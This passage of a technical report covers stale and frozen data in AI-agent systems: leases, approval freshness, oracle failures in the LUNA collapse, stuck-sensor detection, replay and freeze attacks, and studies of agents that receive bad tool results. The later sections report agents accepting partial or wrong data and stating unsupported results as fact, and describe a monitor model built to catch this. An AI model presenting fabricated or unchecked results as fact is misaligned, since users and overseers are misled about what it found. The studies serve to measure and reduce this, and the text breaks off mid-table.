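With a 10-second lease, a delivery time of 0.1 seconds and an allowance of 0.5 seconds, the client must stop using its copy after 9.4 seconds. A fast server clock or a slow client clock is dangerous because the server may allow a change while the client still treats its copy as valid. The opposite errors only cause unnecessary renewals. The clocks don't have to show the same time, as long as the server sends the lease as a duration and their drift has a known limit.

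A longer lease term reduces renewals but makes other clients wait longer when a leaseholder becomes unreachable. In Gray and Cheriton's model, a client that reads a file R times per second and holds leases with a usable term of t seconds sends 1/(1 + Rt) as many requests as one that checks before every read. On the V system, a research operating system, the rate was 0.864 reads per second, so a 10-second lease cut these requests to about 10%. The server's total load was then only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired, so longer terms would have gained little. For a network with a 100-millisecond round trip, terms of 10 to 30 seconds still seemed adequate.

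In the Andrew file system, which Gray and Cheriton used as a comparison, clients' copies of files had no expiry time, and the server notified clients when a file changed. If the server couldn't reach a client, it let the change go ahead, and the client kept using the old file. The designers limited the damage by having clients poll every ten minutes. A short lease would have removed the problem, but whoever wanted to change the file would have had to wait briefly.

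For an agent, the closest everyday equivalent of a lease is a temporary hold, such as a booking site reserving a seat for ten minutes while the customer pays. An appointment calendar with such holds would prevent another caller from taking the three o'clock slot before the agent confirms it. But an agent that abandons its task blocks the slot until the hold lapses. Leases of a few seconds also work poorly with language models. If a model call takes 40 seconds, a 10-second lease lapses before the model answers, so the harness has to renew the lease during the call or ask for a longer one. It also has to leave enough time for the agent's request to reach the service before the lease ends.

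### Limits that depend on the situation

With a single TTL, all readings of the same kind expire at the same age, even though some are much closer to a critical limit than others. If the limit for packet loss is 10%, a network losing 1% of its packets will probably still be under it a minute later, but one losing 9% may not be.

*Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) applies this idea to software that adjusts a running system. A controller proposes an action, such as a change in transmission power, and a language model approves or rejects it. The system keeps changing while the model works, so an approval that was correct when the model began can be wrong when the action takes effect. If the model takes 2 seconds and the controller takes a step every 0.25 seconds, the approval is based on information that is eight steps old.

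Their Freshness-Bounded Shield estimates how long each approval will last:

permitted age = distance to the limit / recent volatility

The volatility is a running average of the reading's change per step, with the latest change weighted at 10%. Suppose the limit for packet loss is 0.10, the current reading is 0.06 and the reading has recently changed by 0.01 per step. The distance to the limit is 0.04, so the approval is good for 4 steps. If the approval is 8 steps old, the Shield rejects it and the system falls back on a default action. If the reading had changed by only 0.002 per step, the same approval would have been good for 20 steps.

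Shraga and colleagues tested the method in five simulations. They used a fixed set of rules in place of the language model to judge each proposed action when it was approved and again eight steps later. The table shows the percentage of approved actions that had become unacceptable by then.

| Simulated system | No expiry | Distance only | Volatility only | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor network | 24.0 | 0 | 23.9 | 0 |
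| Cloud resources | 24.7 | 0 | 24.0 | 0 |
| Self-repairing marketplace | 13.8 | 0 | 8.9 | 1.8 |
| Object detection | 6.8 | 0 | 6.7 | 0 |
| Job dispatch | 3.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A method can reach zero by rejecting almost everything, so the variant that considered only the distance to the limit may not be the best, even though it looks best here. The study measured how much rejections hurt performance only in the sensor network. There, the average score was −960 both with no expiry rule and with the Shield. The distance-only variant scored −1,050, and a fixed maximum age, equivalent to an ordinary TTL, did worst at −1,200. In the other four simulations, the Shield's benefits may have come partly from rejecting more actions than necessary.

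When the checker re-evaluated every proposed action in the sensor network, its verdict had changed in 48% of cases after eight steps and almost as often after one step. A shorter delay would therefore not have solved the problem.

The method offers no guarantee because it uses the average past change instead of the largest possible one. Suppose packet loss has been moving by 0.001 per step and then jumps from 0.04 to 0.06. The new average is 0.0029, so the Shield estimates that 13 steps remain, but if the loss keeps rising by 0.02 per step, it will reach the limit in two. A frozen sensor causes a worse error, since a reading that never changes has no volatility and therefore looks safe. The formula includes a minimum volatility and a maximum age for such cases, but the approval may still last much longer than it should.

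Shraga and colleagues have also not yet tested the Shield with a language model. In a separate test on the sensor network, they had four small or inexpensive models issue the approvals. Depending on the model, 11.5% to 36.8% of approvals were invalid eight steps later, but these figures include approvals that were wrong from the start.

One recommendation is that every approval record what the model checked, when the observation behind it was made, when the approval expires and what the system should do then. A harness could store the same details with any tool result, so that the agent does not mistake an old result for a new one.

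### Whether agents respect an expiry time they are given

Some data arrives with an explicit deadline. A cloud storage service may issue a download link that works for 60 seconds, and a login service may issue a token (a code that proves the user's identity) that works for an hour. *CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents handle such items correctly. It describes each item by its content, its time of issue t, its time to live τ and a test that detects any alteration. An agent succeeds only if it uses the item at or after t and before t + τ, and passes it on unchanged.

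The benchmark has 33 tasks that imitate real web services. Time runs on a virtual clock, a counter that the test program controls, so a slow internet connection does not affect the results. In one task, the agent receives three download links that stay valid for 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and each download takes 8 seconds. An agent that begins with the 10-second link starts its downloads at 0, 8 and 16 seconds and finishes all three. If it leaves that link until last, the link expires 6 seconds before the agent can start downloading it.

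Wang and colleagues ran 38 models three times on every task. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 77.8% of its attempts. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-4o scored 23%, GPT-5 71%, GPT-5.1 49% and GPT-5.2 75%. Most tasks also test exact copying, so these scores do not purely measure how well models handle time, and the drop in GPT-5.1 came mainly from copying errors. In one task that did depend on patience, the agent had to wait when a service limited its requests. GPT-4o passed in most attempts and GPT-5 in none.

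Telling a model what it had done wrong did little to fix timing errors. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a second try at 42 failed attempts. It succeeded in 6 with no hint, 5 with a misleading hint and 8 with a correct one. These differences are small, and the gains came mostly in attempts that had failed because of copying errors. A model that learns it was too late still has no valid link to use. In the one case where the model had sent requests too fast, it failed with the correct hint and succeeded with the misleading one. Wang and colleagues suspect that the correct hint encouraged it to retry even more aggressively.

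They therefore recommend changes to the software around the model. Services should provide machine-readable expiry times, and the harness should enforce waiting periods. The harness can also use a link's expiry time to put the most urgent download first, or to block a request that would arrive too late, without relying on the model to calculate the time left. The benchmark dates from May 2026, and later models may score higher, but these measures take little work and do not depend on which model the harness runs.

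### Price feeds and the LUNA losses

Programs in automated finance have long acted on outside data without a person in between. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, cannot look up a price itself, so it depends on an oracle, a service that writes outside data to the blockchain. Lending services use oracle prices to decide how much a customer may borrow against a deposit.

Chainlink, a large oracle provider, publishes the current price on its feeds only when the market has moved by more than a set percentage or a set time has passed since the last update. Chainlink calls this time the heartbeat.

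A feed that has stopped still returns its last price, so the smart contract has to check whether an update is overdue:

current time − time of last update ≤ promised interval + a small allowance for delay

If the price fails this test, Chainlink advises pausing the application or switching it to another mode of operation. Chronicle, another provider, documents a similar check and recommends setting the limit according to the feed's update frequency and the application's needs. Its sample code also shows how easily a timestamp can be confused with an age. The code stores the time of the last update in a variable named "age" and subtracts it from the current time to get the actual age.

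The limit itself can go out of date. According to Chainlink's *Lower Heartbeat and Deviation Thresholds on Select Arbitrum Data Feeds* (2026), the company shortened the promised interval for nine feeds on one network in April. An application with the old interval hard-coded would keep accepting prices that were overdue under the new one.

In May 2022 the cryptocurrency LUNA lost almost all its value within days. According to Venus Protocol, a lending service that relied on LUNA's Chainlink price feed, the feed reached a built-in minimum price at about 09:20 UTC on May 12 and stopped at $0.107. Venus kept accepting LUNA at that price while the market fell to about $0.01. Its staff noticed the difference four hours later and paused the service at about 15:15, almost six hours after the feed stopped.

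By then, two accounts had deposited 230 million LUNA, The Record's *Collapse of Luna cryptocurrency leads to $11 million exploit on Venus Protocol* (2022) reported. The coins counted as more than $24 million at the frozen price but were worth about $2.3 million on the market. The account holders borrowed about $13.5 million in other currencies against them. Venus later put its shortfall at about $14.2 million. Another lending service, Blizz Finance, lost more than $8.3 million in the same way and shut down.

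Chainlink said that the minimum price was an automatic safeguard against market manipulation, and that it had advised users in its documentation to pause in such a situation. Blizz said it had expected the feed to behave normally. Customers of both lending services would have been better off if the services had checked when the price was last updated, but that check alone might have come too late. Some Chainlink feeds have heartbeat intervals of several hours, and the price of $0.107 would have looked recent enough until the interval had passed. Comparing the feed with a second price source would have revealed the problem as soon as the market moved away from the frozen value. Venus announced that it would add both checks, with a backup feed and an automatic pause for any market without one.

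## Sources that keep answering with frozen or replayed data

A refrigerator relay that returns 4.1 °C for every request can pass every check described so far. It keeps running and sending heartbeats, and if it stamps each reply with the current time, the reading never looks old. To detect the problem, the harness has to examine the values themselves, compare them with other evidence, or require proof that they are recent.

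### Stuck-at faults

Engineers call this kind of failure a stuck-at fault. Borhani, Andalibi and Asgari (2026), in *Tureis*, a method for locating faulty sensors in smart homes, define it as a series of readings that stays constant for longer than expected:

reading at step k = s if τ ≤ k < τ + Δ, and x[k] otherwise

Here x[k] is what a working sensor would have reported, τ is the step at which the fault begins, Δ is its duration and s is the fixed value. A simple limit check catches the fault if s lies outside the normal range, but misses it if the sensor freezes at its last valid reading.

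Such readings can badly degrade the performance of programs that use them. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) added eight types of simulated fault to real sensor histories and measured how much worse seven forecasting models performed. When the models forecast all seven measurements from an electricity transformer for the next 96 hours, stuck sensors were the most harmful fault for five of the seven models, raising their average squared error by 17% to 45%. The largest increase was for Chronos-2, a general-purpose model not trained on the specific task. On road traffic data, stuck sensors raised its error by 91%, while noise, spikes and other distortions of the values raised it by at most 12%.

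How much harm stuck readings do depends on the task. When the models had to forecast only the transformer's oil temperature, noisy or weakened signals did more harm than stuck ones. Windmann and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that Chronos-2 did poorly because nothing in a constant stretch of data indicates a fault, so only context can show whether the sensor has failed or the process is stable. They also note that a data pipeline can mark a gap as missing, but can mark a stuck reading only if a separate detector has found it.

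### Counting repeats

The simplest detector counts how often a source repeats its last value. A frozen source repeats it every time. Suppose that a live source does so with probability p. By Bayes' rule, each repeat then multiplies the odds of a freeze by 1/p:

odds after n repeats = prior odds × (1/p)ⁿ

Solving for n gives the number of repeats needed to reach a chosen level of confidence:

n ≥ ln(target odds / prior odds) / ln(1/p)

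If the odds of a freeze start at 1 to 10,000 and the harness should raise an alarm at 100 to 1, the odds have to grow by a factor of a million.

| Chance that a live source repeats its value (p) | Repeats needed | Time at one reading a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9 | 9 minutes |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 minutes |
| 0.9 | 132 | 2.2 hours |
| 0.99 | 1,375 | 23 hours |
| 0.999 | 13,809 | 9.6 days |

The test works well for a source that changes often, such as a share price, but badly for one that rarely changes, such as the stock count of a slow-selling product. In a vaccine refrigerator that normally holds a steady temperature, the vaccines could have been warm for a day by the time the test detected a stuck temperature reading.

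The formula also assumes that each repeat from a live source is independent of earlier repeats, which is often false. A warehouse count may change every few minutes during the day and not at all at night. If p is estimated from daytime data, the test would raise a false alarm every evening. A safer version ignores p and uses the lengths of past runs. If a working source has produced a run this long in one of every thousand comparable periods, the run multiplies the odds that the source is frozen by a thousand, however many repeats it contains.

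Requesting data too often can also make a working source look frozen. If a service updates its price once a minute and the agent requests it every second, most of the answers are repeats. A check for frozen data should therefore count only readings that should be new measurements.

### Missing noise and motionless counters

Most physical measurements contain small random errors, so a working sensor rarely gives exactly the same reading many times in a row, even when the true value is constant. How well repeated readings reveal a frozen sensor depends on rounding. Suppose a refrigerator stays at exactly 4.1 °C and the sensor's random error has a standard deviation of 0.05 °C. If the sensor reports hundredths of a degree, it repeats a given value at most 8% of the time, and six repeats are enough to reach the 100-to-1 target. If it rounds to the nearest half degree, it reports 4.0 °C more than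 99.8% of the time, and the same test needs about 10,000 repeats. A harness that rounds readings to save space in the model's context should therefore run the test on the original values first.

Ocean scientists use a stuck value test of this type, which flags data when neighboring readings differ by less than the sensor's resolution for more than N repetitions, according to workshop slides from OOIFB (2022), the board that advises a US network of marine observatories. Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, treats six identical readings in a row as a stuck sensor. His software turns the rule off when more than 20% of successive readings are equal, or when more than 5% of readings match an earlier one, because exact matches are then weak evidence of a stuck sensor. At the 20% limit, six identical readings would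 raise the odds of a freeze from 1 in 10,000 to only about 1 in 3.

Noise can also hide a freeze. In *Machine Learning-based vs Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series*, Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues (2024) built two detectors for the motion sensors of a proposed asteroid explorer. Spacecraft usually check readings against fixed limits, so a sensor stuck within those limits goes unnoticed until the error affects other systems. The first detector was a decision tree that looked mainly for a rate of change that drops to zero, and the second was a neural network that examined the last 180 readings. In the table, precision is the share of flagged readings that were really faulty, and recall is the share of faulty readings that the detector flagged.

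| Detector | Sensor | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Rotation | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Decision tree | Acceleration | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Neural network | Rotation | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Neural network | Acceleration | 0.99 | 0.96 |

On the acceleration sensor, every fault the tree missed was a stuck value with noise on top. Most of the neural network's misses were of the same type. This type of fault can occur when noise enters after the point where the value froze, for example in the electronics that digitize the signal.

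These precision figures would not hold in flight, because Gallon and colleagues used simulated data with a balance of normal and faulty readings, while real faults are rare. If half of the test readings were faulty, the neural network's precision of 0.97 means it raised a false alarm on about 3% of normal readings. At that same false alarm rate, if only one reading in a thousand were faulty, about 3% of the network's alarms would be correct.

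Many of an agent's inputs, such as stock counts and order statuses, contain no noise. For these, the source can attach a counter that increases with every new measurement. If the value stays the same while the counter rises, the quantity is steady, but if neither changes, the source has not taken a new measurement. The component that takes the measurement has to advance the counter, because if a relay does it, the counter keeps rising even when the sensor behind the relay has failed.

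### Comparison with related sources

A frozen source stops following events that affect its neighbors. Electricity grids offer a good test, because devices called synchrophasors measure voltage many times a second at different substations and mark the readings with a shared time. Zhu and Hill (2020), in *Cost-Effective Bad Synchrophasor Data Detection Based on Unsupervised Time Series Data Analytics*, cite estimates that 10% to 30% of such measurements in China contain bad data of some kind. Their detection method works as follows:

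1. Collect five seconds of voltage readings from five neighboring buses (junctions where power lines meet), at 100 readings per second.
2. Cut the readings into overlapping stretches of half a second.
3. For each stretch, find the most similar other stretch in the collection.
4. Flag the stretch if even its closest match is unusually distant, by more than six standard deviations above the average.

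The distance between two stretches of m readings is

d = √(2m(1 − r))

where r is their correlation. With m = 50, stretches of identical shape have a distance of 0 and unrelated ones a distance of 10. (The correlation of a perfectly constant stretch is undefined, so a program needs a separate rule for that case.)

In one simulation, a bus stopped updating while the grid was almost steady. Its readings looked normal even when enlarged, but the method detected the freeze from slight differences among the five buses. In a real case on the China Southern grid, one of seven substations in a region sent old values for 1.6 seconds, just as a fault disturbed the grid. On its own, that substation's record looked like a small dip after a sudden increase in demand. Records from the other six showed that it had missed a much larger event.

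In 4,000 simulated windows of data with freezes, spikes and forged readings, Zhu and Hill's method missed bad data in 1.1% of windows and raised a false alarm in 3.7%. With a new window every second, that would be about two false alarms a minute. Normal operation might produce fewer, because the simulations all involved grid disturbances. Two rival methods trained on labeled examples were about 96% accurate on the conditions they were trained on but fell to 89% and 93% on new ones, which shows that a detector trained on old data can itself go stale. Zhu and Hill's method, which needed no training, stayed at 95%.

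An agent can use the same principle with far less data. For example, it can compare a supplier's stock feed with that supplier's recent deliveries, or one price feed with another, as Venus could have done with LUNA. The sources must be independent, because if two websites copy their prices from the same exchange, both will freeze at the same time and their prices will still match.

A disagreement between sources also doesn't show which one is wrong. *A Probabilistic Model For Sensor Validation* (Ibargüengoytia, Sucar and Vadera, 2013) describes how one fault can make working sensors seem faulty when a program predicts each sensor from the others. If sensor B freezes, the predictions for A and C, which depend on B, also go wrong, so all three seem faulty. The paper's system therefore first detects a possible fault, then separates the real fault from the apparent ones. Borhani and colleagues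 handle multiple faults by removing them one at a time. When their program identifies a faulty sensor, it hides that sensor's data and evaluates the rest again, so the bad readings no longer distort the other predictions. On data from five smart-home collections, it located faulty sensors more accurately than the earlier methods they compared it with, usually within minutes.

Real events can also look like faults. A refrigerator with its door open reads warmer than its neighbors because it is warmer. *The Perils of Detecting Measurement Faults in Environmental Monitoring Networks* (Gupchup, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) found that two common fault detectors could classify real events as faults in a network of soil sensors. When tuned to avoid this, the detectors missed most of the actual faults. For an agent, discarding a correct alarm as a sensor error may be worse than acting on a stale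 reading. FirstEnergy's operator made that mistake in 2003 when he dismissed a correct telephone report.

### When a source and the world drift apart

Some discrepancies are too small to notice in any single reading. A method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds them up. Let z be the difference between a reading and its expected value, in standard deviations. After each reading, the program calculates

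g = max(0, previous g + z − k)

and raises an alarm when g exceeds a threshold H. The allowance k makes the sum shrink back toward zero while only random noise is present. A second sum, with the sign of z reversed, watches for changes in the other direction. The Page-Hinkley test is a close relative that uses the running average of past readings as the expected value.

Klymenko uses k = 0.5 and H = 8. If the average shifts by one standard deviation, g grows by 0.5 per reading and the alarm comes after about 16 readings. A shift of two standard deviations triggers it after about 6. With pure noise, these settings produce a false alarm roughly once in 10,000 readings.

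The method can detect a frozen source if the harness applies it to the difference between two sources. Suppose the refrigerator's sensor is stuck on one value, a second thermometer still works, and the difference between their readings normally varies by 0.2 °C. If the refrigerator warms by 0.1 °C per reading, z is 0.5, then 1, then 1.5, and so on. Ignoring noise, g passes 8 at the seventh reading, when the gap is 0.7 °C.

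CUSUM cannot show which side of the comparison moved. Klymenko proves this for a single sensor with a short argument. The reading is the sum of the true value, the sensor's bias and random noise:

y = x + b + noise

A rise of 2 in either the true value x or the bias b raises y by 2, so no test that uses y alone can tell the two cases apart better than by guessing, however long it runs. The same is true of slow drifts.

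The missing information has to come from elsewhere, such as a physical limit or a second instrument. If a tank's water level cannot rise by more than 1 cm a minute, a reading that jumps 10 cm in two minutes must be wrong. A second instrument can measure how fast the quantity is changing, as a flow meter on the tank's inlet does. Adding up the flow gives an independent estimate of the level. If the level sensor drifts, the gap between its reading and this estimate grows in proportion to the elapsed time t, while the accumulated noise in the estimate grows only with √t, so the drift eventually becomes detectable.

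In Klymenko's simulations, the software with one sensor detected 207 sensor drifts but attributed only 2 of them to the sensor and 176 to a real change in the process. With the second instrument, it attributed 198 of 213 correctly. For stuck sensors, the software named the right cause in at least 99% of the cases it detected.

The software performed worse on real data. In the simulations, it detected 96% of events across all thirteen types, with one false alarm every four or five hours. When Klymenko inserted the same events into recordings from an industrial water system, it detected 81%, with 3.6 false alarms an hour. On recordings where other researchers had disturbed such a system by hand, it detected 32 of 33 disturbances but raised 46 false alarms an hour, four times as many as a much simpler method.

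The same ambiguity applies to an agent's world model. Suppose an agent predicts daily orders from last year's pattern, and the order feed falls further and further below the prediction. The feed may be losing orders, or customers may have left, making the prediction out of date. A change detector can trigger an investigation, but if the agent "corrects" whichever of the two it trusts less, it may discard the accurate one.

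### Replay and freeze attacks

An attacker can also make a source stale on purpose. In a replay attack, the attacker records genuine messages and sends them again later. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps presenting the same old state so the victim doesn't learn of anything newer. A digital signature alone doesn't prevent either attack, because an old message's signature remains valid.

Some tests for accidental freezes also help against replayed data. A replay of varying data passes the repeat test, but Klymenko's software also flags four consecutive readings if each exactly equals one of the previous 256. An attacker can avoid that check by adding a little noise. Comparison with other sources is harder to evade. Zhu and Hill inserted oscillations from a grid's own past into one bus's data, and their method detected the forgery because the pattern did not fit the neighboring buses. An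 attacker who controls all the sources could still replay old data that is consistent across them.

Software updates are a well-studied case. An attacker who can keep a computer from learning about an update can go on exploiting the flaw that the update repairs. The Update Framework, a specification for secure update systems, addresses this with files that expire quickly. An automated process frequently signs a small timestamp file, which gives the version number and a digital fingerprint of a second file that lists the current state of the repository. A program looking for updates proceeds as follows:

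1. It records the time at which the check begins and uses that time for every expiry test, so that a file cannot expire halfway through.
2. It updates its list of trusted keys and checks that the list has not expired.
3. It downloads the timestamp file and verifies the signature.
4. It compares the file's version number with the last one it accepted. A lower number indicates a rollback attack, in which the attacker offers something older than the program has already seen.
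5. It compares the expiry time with the recorded start time. If the file has expired, it stops and reports a possible freeze attack.
6. It downloads the other files and checks their fingerprints, signatures, version numbers and expiry times.

If each timestamp file is valid for one day, an attacker can hide an update for at most a day before the program detects a problem. The framework guarantees only this detection. The attacker can still block the update, and how the program should respond is a separate decision. The Update Framework's *Security* page states the general principle that trust should expire unless it is renewed, which is also the idea behind a lease.

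When the version number in step 4 equals the last accepted one, the specification requires the program to stop without an error, since this normally means that nothing has changed. An attacker can therefore resend the same file to make the program stop before the expiry test in step 5. To close this gap, implementers need to have the program also check whether the timestamp file it already holds has expired.

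The automated process needs its signing key on a networked computer, where an attacker is more likely to steal it. Under this design, a thief could pass off an old version as current only until the other files expired, and could not make computers install forged software.

An agent's data feeds could use the same scheme. Every minute, a supplier could sign a statement such as "the current price list is version 418, valid until 10:05". The agent's harness would record the highest version it had received and reject anything older or expired. This would work even if the list came through an untrusted copy.

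### Challenges with a fresh random number

A receiver that can contact the source directly can demand proof that an answer is fresh. It sends a nonce, an unpredictable random number, and the source signs its answer together with that number, so an attacker cannot have recorded the answer in advance. Nonces are a standard tool in remote attestation, in which one computer proves to another what software it is running. *Nonce-based Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Signing Requests (CSRs)* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026) is a draft of rules for using them when a device applies for a digital certificate.

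A signed value can be old even when a nonce proves that the signature is new. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the internet standards body IETF, gives the example of a device that stores values at startup and signs them much later, once it has a network connection. The refrigerator relay would also pass the challenge, because it would correctly sign each new nonce together with the 4.1 °C from its dead sensor.

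To limit the age of the value, the source has to report how long before signing it took the measurement. The receiver can then calculate

maximum age = (time of checking − time of sending the nonce) + (time of signing − time of measurement)

The receiver times the challenge and the answer on its own clock, and the source times the measurement and the signing on its clock, so the two clocks do not have to agree. If the answer arrives 2 seconds after the challenge and the source reports a measurement 40 seconds before signing, the value is at most 42 seconds old. This limit holds only if the reported delay is accurate and is counted from when the sensor produced the value, not from when a relay passed it on.

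Nonces require an extra exchange of messages, and the source has to sign a separate answer for every receiver. Signed timestamps suit data that many agents read, because the source can sign one file and any number of copies can be passed around. The IETF document also describes a compromise, in which a central service regularly broadcasts a new identifier and every sender includes the latest one in its messages. Receivers then don't have to keep track of individual nonces. However, an attacker who can alter the broadcasts can keep everyone on the same identifier forever, and an attacker who only delays them can make old messages pass as new.

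### The need for a trustworthy clock

Every expiry test compares a time in the message with a clock. If an attacker sets the receiver's clock back by a week, files that expired up to a week ago become valid again. The same can happen by accident when an operator pauses a virtual machine and resumes it days later, because its clock may be behind until it synchronizes. A date that the harness wrote into the context days earlier creates a similar risk.

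The clock therefore needs as much protection as the signing keys. Many processors have a protected area for sensitive programs, but according to the IETF document, the only clock is often outside that area, so the protected program cannot rely on it. A nonce partly avoids this problem because the receiver needs only a timer to measure the seconds between its challenge and the answer. The harness can also store the latest time found in any signed message. If its own clock shows an earlier time, either that clock is wrong or the sender's was, and the harness should not rely on expiry tests until it has determined which.

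## Whether agents notice tools that fail without an error

The checks described so far run in the harness or at the source. In a system without them, only the language model could notice that a tool result is bad. Researchers use fault injection to test whether it does, making a tool fail on purpose during a task and recording what the agent does next.

### A broken calculator

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) first tested five models on 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), and gave them calculator outputs with a changed digit, an extra or missing digit, or the wrong sign. The models often copied the wrong result and made up a justification for it. Their accuracy was as much as 47% lower than without a calculator.

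A one-line warning that the tool could be wrong helped the weaker models most. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81%, but GPT-4's only from 86% to 89%. The task was also easier when a model only had to accept or reject the output. GPT-4 then judged at least 91% of outputs correctly under every prompt.

Models caught more errors in problems they could solve without the calculator. Arithmetic is therefore a favorable case, because the model can estimate the answer itself. An agent looking up the number of boxes in a warehouse cannot estimate the count this way.

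### Explicit errors and plausible wrong values

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, studied agents in the middle of longer tasks. The 24 tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with simulated services such as a file system, a trading platform and a travel agency. A layer between the agent and these services injected one of four faults, once per trial:

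- The call timed out.
- The tool disappeared, and the agent received a message that it was unavailable.
- The tool rejected the call as if its developers had renamed a parameter.
- The call succeeded and the result had the right form, but its content was wrong. For example, a number was off by 20% to 60%, or a list had lost an item.

Kraishan tested three pairs of models, from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each pair had a reasoning model, which deliberates at length before it answers, and an ordinary model. There were 1,920 trials, a fifth of them without a fault. Another language model, which was not told which trials contained faults, read each response and judged whether the agent had treated the tool result as a problem.

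| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| Timeout | 91.6% |
| Message that the tool was missing | 91.2% |
| Message that a parameter was wrong | 91.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| Correct result | 26.8% |

Agents noticed the three explicit errors almost equally often (91.3% of the time overall), although each error calls for a different response. The agents seem to react more to the error message than to the content of a result.

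The 58.8% is probably too high, because agents also reported problems after 26.8% of correct results. If they raised unfounded objections equally often after wrong values, they noticed the actual error in only (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8), or about 44%, of trials. But an agent that noticed an error and didn't mention it was counted as not noticing.

Wrong values had little effect on the final state of the simulated services. After a wrong value, 60.4% of trials ended in the same state as a fault-free run, while two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state 63.3% of the time. Many wrong values appeared only in what the agent told its user, so a benchmark that checks only the final state would miss the harm.

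Kraishan also tried telling the agent in the prompt to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what it expected. The two Claude models tested noticed 60.6% of wrong values without this instruction and 59.6% with it.

### Answers built on partial data

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, looked at the agent's final answer instead of its reaction. They gave four models 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and injected nine types of fault. Each of the 2,100 runs with faults ended in a correct answer, an honest report of failure, or a "fabrication", in which the agent stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact. The table shows some of the fault types.

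| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| All nine types | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

In one run, the tool returned only half of the rows, so the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The agent correctly added up the rows it received but did not notice that the others were missing, so "fabrication" is a harsh word for this mistake.

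In what Kaynar and colleagues call silent ingestion, the agent accepts bad data the first time it receives it, without retrying or flagging the problem, and bases its answer on that data. Their best evidence is an experiment that changed only the content of the tool's reply. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it reported that the data was unavailable.

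The paper also reports that agents fabricated more often when they had retried a visibly failing call at most once (20.7%) than when they had retried it three or more times (7.0%). This is weaker evidence, because refused permissions lead to both more retries and more honest reports. In 91% of runs with partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once. Repeating it would have returned the same bad data, as with a frozen source, but in every task agents could have found the answer another way.

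To reduce fabrication, Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor, a second and stronger language model that can send the agent advice once an error has appeared. The agent's final answer then goes through four checks, the first three done by ordinary code:

1. Grounding: the monitor objects if none of the main values in the answer appears in any tool output.
2. Surface: if the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
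3. Recompute: the code recalculates sums, averages and counts from the retrieved rows. It does this before the grounding check can object, because a correct total may not appear in any tool output.
4. Drift: the language model judges whether the answer addresses the original question.

The agent can revise its answer once after an objection. The monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. On partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the coded checks alone did not reduce it. The monitor gives advice only after an error has appeared, so it did not act in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs. The final checks also let most of these answers through, because the answers matched the rows the agent had received. The checks would let a stale value through for the same reason.

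### Newer models and more obvious errors

Many of the models in these experiments are small or inexpensive, but stronger ones have similar problems. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on ToolMaze, a benchmark with 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. It compares explicit errors with "implicit" ones, in which the result has the right form but makes no sense. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of three models completed. It covers only faults that affected the first call, which a single retry would have fixed.

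| Model | No fault | Explicit error | Implicit error | Implicit error, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 | 5.8 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.8 | 68.0 | 12.0 | 25.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 59.8 | 6.8 | 43.3 |

The last column shows the results when the prompt told agents that tools might fail, what to look for in their outputs, and when to stop. This prompt helped far more than Kraishan's one-line reminder, perhaps because the errors were also more obvious. Zhu and colleagues required every implicit error to be detectable by common sense or basic logic, without outside verification. Examples include a stock of −5 items or a record last updated before it was created. A prompt can tell an agent to look for such contradictions, but partial data may contain none. When Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to fabricate a value, fabrication fell overall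 but not on partial data.

Larger models are not much better at recovering. Among six models with published weights, a tenfold increase in size added about 18 percentage points to the success rate when there were no faults, but only 5 to the rate of recovery from faults. In a later experiment, three frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, reported a wrong count in 59.0% to 89.4% of runs with silent faults when the harness had no safeguard, according to *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026).

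Agents also need to know what to do about a bad result. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) derived rules from normal tool results, for example that a certain number is always positive or that one date never precedes another. When a result broke a rule, their software attached a note that described the violation and listed other tools the agent could use. On difficult ToolMaze tasks with implicit errors, these notes raised the completion rate of four models from 10.9% to 28.1%. Without the list of tools, the notes had no measurable effect.

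The rules were less effective against errors modeled on real incidents, detecting only about 46%. They caught most errors in structured values such as numbers, but only 22% of those in plausible text. A stale value normally breaks no such rule, because it was a normal result when the source recorded it.

### Whether reasoning helps

The evidence on reasoning appears to conflict:

| Study | Comparison | Effect of more reasoning |
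|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Reasoning model and ordinary model from the same family | Noticed 9.3 points fewer faults |
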